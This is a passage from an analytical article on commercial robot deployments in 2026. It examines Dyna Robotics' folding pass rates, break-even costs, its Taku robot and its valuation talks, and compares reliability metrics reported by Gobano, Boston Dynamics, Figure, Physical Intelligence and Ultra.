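According to Sacra's profile, Dyna's reward model labels successes and errors automatically, so the robot could in principle flag doubtful folds for an attendant. But the rejects in the customer test were the folds that still failed after the robot had made its own corrections, and they may be exactly the errors its scoring misses.

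### Volume, and how long the job takes by hand

Under these assumptions, the early runs of 480 napkins a shift could not have paid for themselves, even with perfect folds. With one shift a day, the fee alone would have equaled an attendant's pay for 31 seconds of work per napkin, while folding one by hand takes 20 seconds. At 1,590 napkins a day, the fee falls to about nine and a half seconds of pay per napkin. Dyna's statement about the return-on-investment threshold is therefore plausible, but speed may have mattered more than quality in reaching it.

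A robot with an 87% pass rate needs about 1,100 napkins a day to break even if each napkin takes three seconds to check. A restaurant that serves 200 people a night won't use that many.

The length of the job matters just as much. Ma's comparison in April 2025 implied that a person takes 61 seconds to fold a napkin. If that is right and redoing one takes 66 seconds, the robot breaks even at a pass rate of 27%, so DYNA-1 would have been worth renting at 46%.

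Towels are quicker to fold, so a robot saves less time on each one. Aigazine reported that folding more than 200,000 towels by robot at Monster Laundry in three months had saved "hundreds of staff hours". If that means fewer than 1,000 hours, the saving was at most 18 seconds a towel. With the same assumed wage and fee, one robot has to save 375 hours in three months to cover its cost, and two robots sharing the work would have to save 750. "Hundreds" could be more or less than either figure.

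Craig Taylor's estimate that the robot could break even is better evidence than this one because he knew the fee. But he told Laundromat Resource that he made the estimate before the robot arrived, based on the weight of his clients' laundry.

Any saving also depends on what happens to the freed time. In the napkin example, the robot at an 87% pass rate cuts the attendant's work from 250 hours a month to 78, which frees 172 hours, or about one full-time job. If the restaurant keeps the same staff and has nothing else for them to do, it pays their wages as well as the robot's fee.

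Monster Laundry had other work, and because folding was the bottleneck, the shop could take in more laundry. That makes the robot worth more to a growing business than to one with a fixed number of towels to fold.

### When 87% on the first day is enough

The 87% pass rate came from a test without any data from the site, so for a paying customer it is better understood as a starting point. In August, Dyna Robotics promised that DYNA-2 could learn new tasks with "just hours of local fine-tuning", and Sacra's profile describes nightly updates to the model.

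Suppose the restaurant's robot improves steadily to 95% over two months. In those months, it saves $2,850 if it starts at 87% but loses $225 if it starts at 46%. After that, it saves $1,725 a month in either case. The higher start is therefore worth about $3,000 to the customer, or one month's fee.

It is worth more to Dyna. A trainer who spends two months full time at the site costs over $8,000 even at the attendant's wage, which is nearly three months of fees. A robot trainer probably earns more than that. A company can afford this for its first few customers, but repeating it at hundreds of sites would be very expensive.

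Michelle Taylor said the trainer at Monster Laundry also took the folded items and checked them when her attendant didn't get there in time. A pilot can look cheaper to the customer than ordinary service would, because the supplier's staff do some of the checking.

A starting pass rate of 87% is good enough if the napkins are easy to check and refold and the rate keeps rising. The Taylors saw speed and quality improve within two months, and output rose steeply in the restaurant pilot. Neither case involved a DYNA-2 robot that started at 87%, so it is still unknown whether such a robot would reach 95%, or how quickly.

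The calculation also counts each reject as only 25 seconds of work. That is fair for cloth, since a bad fold doesn't damage it, but would be wrong for food, where a bad cut wastes the ingredient. Dyna's next robot is meant to chop vegetables.

### Taku, the robot on wheels

Dyna introduced Taku in September 2026, together with a new version of its software, Dyna-2.1. Taku is a semi-humanoid robot on a wheeled base, named after *takumi*, the Japanese word for a master craftsman. Dyna said it can load washers, fold towels, chop vegetables and stock shelves, according to ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026).

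Unlike the folding robots, Taku is meant to do a whole job. TMTPost describes it loading and running a washing machine, moving the clothes to a dryer, taking them out, folding them and putting them on a shelf. At Monster Laundry, an attendant still had to bring dry towels to the folding robot and collect the pile.

Longer jobs are harder to get right. If a load of laundry takes seven steps and the robot does each one properly 98% of the time, all seven go well only 87% of the time. The robot can correct some mistakes along the way, but a pass rate that is acceptable for one fold would be much too low for each step of a long job. At 87% per step, all seven would go well only 38% of the time.

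Ma described the body as a compromise between a humanlike shape, which suits DYNA-2's human video, and a robot that can start work now. He said a wheeled base with arms can already do a great deal. Wheels are also cheaper than legs. PYMNTS attributes the low price of Weave's home robot partly to its lack of legs, which need costly motors to move their joints.

Taku has no five-fingered hands either. Ma said the hardware is immature and that people find such hands much harder, and therefore slower, to operate by remote control than grippers. A robot learns its tasks partly from recordings of remote control, so slow demonstrations are likely to teach it to work slowly, and the napkin figures show how expensive that can be.

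Taku was a preview in October, and there is no public pass rate for it at any task. Dyna told ABC News that "the technology" was already in use in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, which describes Dyna's robots in general rather than Taku. The laundry room in TMTPost's report could belong to a customer or to Dyna. The paid work with named customers up to December was folding.

Dyna was also asked whether such robots would replace people. According to Woo (2026) in *AI Robot Taku*, it said they would take over repetitive work so that employees could focus on other responsibilities. But it also expected service businesses to change how they manage their workforce, since robots could now do jobs on their own that used to need a lot of people. The second statement fits the business case better, because a hotel that pays for Taku has to either find more work for its staff or employ fewer people.

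### Talks at $3 billion

On 2 December 2026 Business Insider reported that Dyna was in talks to raise $300 million at a $3 billion valuation. Faisal, who summarised the report the next day, wrote that its source was a person familiar with the deal. The venture firm DCVC was likely to be one of the lead investors, but the terms could still change. Dyna declined to comment.

The valuation would be about five times that of September 2025, which Bloomberg Law's *Dyna Robotics Raises $120 Million in Funding From Nvidia, Amazon* (2025) put at more than $600 million. Investors were valuing the whole field generously. In October, Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) reported that Physical Intelligence was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion without any revenue.

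Dyna has paying customers, but Faisal found no reported revenue figures. The company expects to have hundreds of robots working in logistics firms, factories and data centres, as well as hotels and restaurants, by the first half of 2027. If it had 500 robots at work and charged Flippy's price of $3,000 a month for each, they would bring in $18 million a year, less than 1% of the proposed valuation.

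The price therefore makes sense only if Dyna grows far beyond napkins and towels. Ma told the podcast Silicon Valley 101 that the company chooses its research problems with the aim of eventually building and deploying tens of thousands of robots. At the same fee, 30,000 robots would bring in about $1.1 billion a year.

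## How other companies measured working robots in 2026

In November 2026 the French start-up Gobano Robotics reported that its robot had folded white towels for an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate, a higher percentage than Dyna's 87%. The laundry belongs to the French Henri Wartner Group, according to Nikitas (2026), in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*.

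DeGeurin (2026) pointed out in *Robots are finally folding towels* that the robot had only 68% of a human worker's throughput. At that rate, the robot does about 12 hours of a person's work in 18 hours, or one and a half ordinary shifts. Both percentages are Gobano's own.

When the gripper misses or a towel lands awkwardly, the robot checks the result and can start again without help. Gobano's chief executive, Ziad Khoury, wrote that the robots "try, fail sometimes, but eventually get there". The 99.5% therefore probably includes towels that took several tries. Because retries raise the success rate but lower the throughput, the two numbers are easier to interpret together.

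DYNA-1's napkin run in April 2025 was very similar, with 99.4% success over 24 hours at 60% of a person's throughput. Gobano's test was more realistic in that it took place in a working laundry.

### Boxes, packages and hours

Boston Dynamics counts the boxes that its Stretch robots unload from trailers and shipping containers onto a conveyor belt. By December 2026 the robots had unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customer sites in North America and Europe, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The fleet now unloads about 800,000 a week for companies such as DHL, Gap and Maersk.

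That total is strong commercial evidence, since a robot can't reach it unless customers keep using it. When the total was one million, Boston Dynamics' *Warehouse Robotics* still called Stretch "a very early-stage product".

But a running total leaves out failures. *Where autonomy works*, a review of robot abilities by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from interviews with roboticists that reliability in such warehouse work is above 99%, and possibly 99.9%. At 800,000 boxes a week, 99% would mean 8,000 failures and 99.9% would mean 800. The difference matters to the warehouse because somebody has to deal with many of those boxes.

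Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, counted both packages and hours. In May 2026 it streamed live video of its robots sorting packages. According to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026), the original plan was for eight hours, but after 200 hours three robots had sorted about 249,560 packages, which works out to one every 2.9 seconds.

*Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, from humanoid.guide, reported that the robots worked at Figure's headquarters, not at a customer's warehouse, and took turns during the run. The 200 hours therefore measure how long the sorting station ran rather than how long any one robot worked.

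Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed "zero failures" after the first day. Outside experts noticed pauses and occasional errors, according to Goargula AI News (2026), which summarised a Business Insider report. Both accounts can be true if Adcock meant that the work never stopped. In an earlier one-hour demonstration, Figure claimed 95% accuracy at a similar job. If the robots were still 95% accurate in May, they would have mishandled about 12,500 packages in 200 hours, even if the work never stopped.

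In February 2026, Physical Intelligence published results from two partners in a post called *The Physical Intelligence Layer*. Its model ran a laundry robot from Weave Robotics at Sea Breeze Cleaners, and the robot worked autonomously 92% of the time. With the start-up Ultra, the model packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. Both numbers come from RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026).

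At 92% autonomy, a robot works by itself for all but 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. If a remote operator covers those minutes, one person could look after at most 12 robots, and fewer in practice because two robots will sometimes need help at once. Ultra employs a remote intervention team, and in a comment on Physical Intelligence's site it credited the newer model with faster cycles, more successes and "less fatigue" for that team.

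A manager can plan staffing from an autonomy rate, but the rate doesn't measure quality, since a robot could fold every shirt badly and still be 100% autonomous.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure's other test of 2026 is closer to Dyna's. To test its new model, Helix 2.5, the company rented 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes in which it had collected no data. The robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels.

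According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the toy task. A single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. Figure used one fixed checkpoint per task and checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the task data. It had trained the robot on all three tasks elsewhere, so "zero-shot" meant much the same as it does at Dyna.

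爱范儿 (2026), in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, reported that Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) in a blind evaluation. Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, gave success rates of 67% for making beds and 40% for tidying toys. If Figure divided the trials evenly among the three tasks, the success rate for towels was about 62%.

This score is low, but it is more useful than many higher ones because readers know the number of trials, the number of homes and the rules. With 14 trials per home, the 420 trials would be worth about 183 independent ones if the within-home correlation were 0.1. The margin of error for homes of this kind would then be about 7 points, far smaller than a single site could give.

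A model trained on the same task data, but not pre-trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, succeeded only 9% of the time. This supports Dyna's view that learning from people helps a robot in new places. However, that model started from random weights. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model trained on images and text, and a model built that way would have been a stronger baseline.

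The success rate also doesn't measure speed. In Figure's video, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). At that rate, it would fold fewer than 50 towels an hour.

In July, Sunday Robotics claimed 99% success at folding laundry in unfamiliar homes, according to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026). The gap between 99% and the roughly 62% for Figure's robot may come from better folding, different rules, or both. Figure's robot also had to put the folded towels in a basket.

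### Why 99.5% doesn't beat 87%

In the table below, every figure comes from a company that built the robot or its model, or from one of its partners.

| Robot and job | Measure | Result | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gobano, towels | Success per attempt | 99.5% over 18 hours | Industrial laundry |
| DYNA-2, job not named | Quality pass rate | 87% | Customer site new to the model |
| Helix 2.5, housework | Complete success per trial | 56% of 420 trials | 30 homes new to the model |
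| Weave, laundry | Time without human help | 92% | Cleaning business |
| Ultra, packing | Items per hour | 165 | Warehouse |
| Stretch, boxes | Total items | Over 50 million | Many customers' warehouses |
| Figure, packages | Hours without stopping | 200 | Figure's headquarters |

Gobano built its robot for towels and presumably prepared it for that laundry. Gobano's success rate is therefore best compared with the pass rate in Dyna's own buildings, which was close to 100%, rather than with the 87%. Even that comparison is rough, because Dyna's graders applied a quality standard, while Gobano's figure may include towels with crooked edges.

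DYNA-1's results show the risk of ranking the two companies by these numbers. Its 99.4% success rate alone could have put it level with Gobano's robot, but its later 46% pass rate alone might have led a reader to dismiss it.

Gobano's robot could do better or worse than DYNA-2 in an unfamiliar hotel laundry. To find out, somebody would have to run both robots there on the same towels with the same grader. A second test at the Henri Wartner laundry, after both companies had a month to prepare, could easily have a different winner.

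### What the first day is worth

A pass rate at a new site gives some idea of how much adjustment a robot will need at the next customer's site. Gobano's 99.5% can't be used to estimate this, because a company could reach that rate after a weekend of adjustments or after a year of them. Epoch AI found that companies rarely demonstrate that their robots' skills carry over to new places, and advised readers not to assume that they do unless a company has shown it.

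Figure measured the saving in data. Helix 02 had needed recordings from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and worked in 30 unfamiliar homes, where its 56% success rate matched Helix 02's at a single prepared site. Preparing Helix 02 separately for all 30 homes might have taken up to 60 times as much data as Helix 2.5 used. The real saving would probably be smaller, since recordings from the first few homes would help in the rest. A 56% success rate is also too low for paid work, so Figure would still have to improve the robot.

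Improvement can be slow. When the Chinese company Xiaomi launched a robot that inserts self-tapping nuts, it succeeded 90.2% of the time, and the robot took about four months to reach 98%, according to the essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*. Its failure rate fell from 9.8% to 2%, halving about every seven and a half weeks.

If rejects at one of Dyna's customers also halved every seven and a half weeks, a robot that started with an 87% pass rate would reach 98% in under five months, while one that started at 46% would need more than eight. If each site needed one engineer throughout, starting at 87% would save about three and a half months of the engineer's time per customer, or about 30 years across 100 customers.

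This estimate is probably too high. Early mistakes are usually easier to fix than late ones, so a robot that starts at 46% should improve faster at first. A new-site pass rate also leaves out the time needed to carry in the robot, connect it and train the staff. Still, that rate and Figure's measure are the only ones in the table directly relevant to whether a company can add customers faster than it adds engineers.

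### The case for preparing every site

Judging by Stretch, many customers can use a robot even if it doesn't handle much variety. Boston Dynamics (2026) limits Stretch to rectangular cardboard boxes with taped or glued flaps and sides between 6 and 36 inches long. It works in standard containers and a few kinds of trailer. Epoch AI says it is autonomous only while unloading, so an employee has to bring it to the right place.

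Shipping companies standardised containers long ago, so Boston Dynamics' robots work in much the same space at nearly every customer.

*How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that useful work mostly requires success rates of 97 to 99.9%, and that the easiest way to reach them is to narrow the problem. If a part always arrives in the same position under the same lamp, engineers can record nearly everything that might happen and train a small model on it, so the robot doesn't need to generalise.

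By this standard, DYNA-2's 87% is too low, and a customer might reasonably prefer a simpler robot that reaches 99% after two weeks of preparation. Epoch AI likewise accepts robots whose skills don't transfer, in warehouses and factories that owners can arrange around the robot.

The choice partly depends on the number of customers. In an invented example, a general model costs an extra $20 million to develop and saves $40,000 of preparation at each site, so it pays for itself after 500 sites. If engineers find a cheaper way to prepare sites and the saving falls to $10,000, it takes 2,000 sites. A company with a few dozen customers could easily be better off preparing each site separately.

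Laundries and restaurants are somewhere between a factory and a home. At Monster Laundry, Dyna's robot already worked inside an enclosure. A company could remove most of the differences in height and light by shipping the same enclosure everywhere, with its own table, lamp and cameras. The linen would be much harder to standardise because it belongs to the customer's clients.

A robot may also have to be prepared more than once. Evan Beard, chief executive of the robot maker Standard Bots, said on a New York Tech Week panel that customers worry about what happens if next month's orders change, Manufacturing Dive reported. They expect to pay again for a specialist to get the robot ready for the new work. A restaurant that changes its napkins or how it folds them would have the same problem with a robot prepared only for the old napkins or fold.

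The essay also gives two reasons to doubt the value of learning from deployments. A robot that already works well seldom fails, so it produces few examples of the mistakes its engineers need to fix. At a 99% pass rate, 1,000 attempts yield only ten rejects to learn from. Lessons from one tightly controlled job may also be of little use in the next. These are fair objections to Lindon Gao's claim that Dyna's models improve with every customer. They apply less to the human video used to train DYNA-2, which comes from thousands of places where Dyna has no robots.

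### The label that came off

Companies have also learned that a robot can fail at a customer's site because of a difference from the laboratory that they hadn't noticed or prepared for. Oliver Ortlieb of Ultra described a sorting robot that worked perfectly through a couple of weeks of tests. At the customer's site, its suction gripper tore the shipping label off the first package it reached for. Labels take time to stick properly, and those in Ultra's laboratory had been on their boxes for two to four weeks.

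That attempt could have been a success in a count of packages moved, but it would have failed a quality check because nobody can deliver a package without its label.

Standard Bots had a hardware problem instead. An acidic compound at one customer's site ate through the robot's protective rubber-like seals. More training on towels or boxes would not have prevented the damage, and a short test on the first day would probably have missed it.

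Ortlieb expects autonomy and hardware to take a long time to become even 99.9% reliable, so he designs systems that recover gracefully from failures. At 165 items an hour, a robot with 99.9% reliability still fails about once every six hours. Ultra now ships every robot with a keyboard, video and mouse system, which one of its earliest robots lacked.

Beard wants to go further and mail the robot to customers, who would install it themselves without a manual. Customers would then be the first to discover problems like the torn label, with no engineer on site to fix them.
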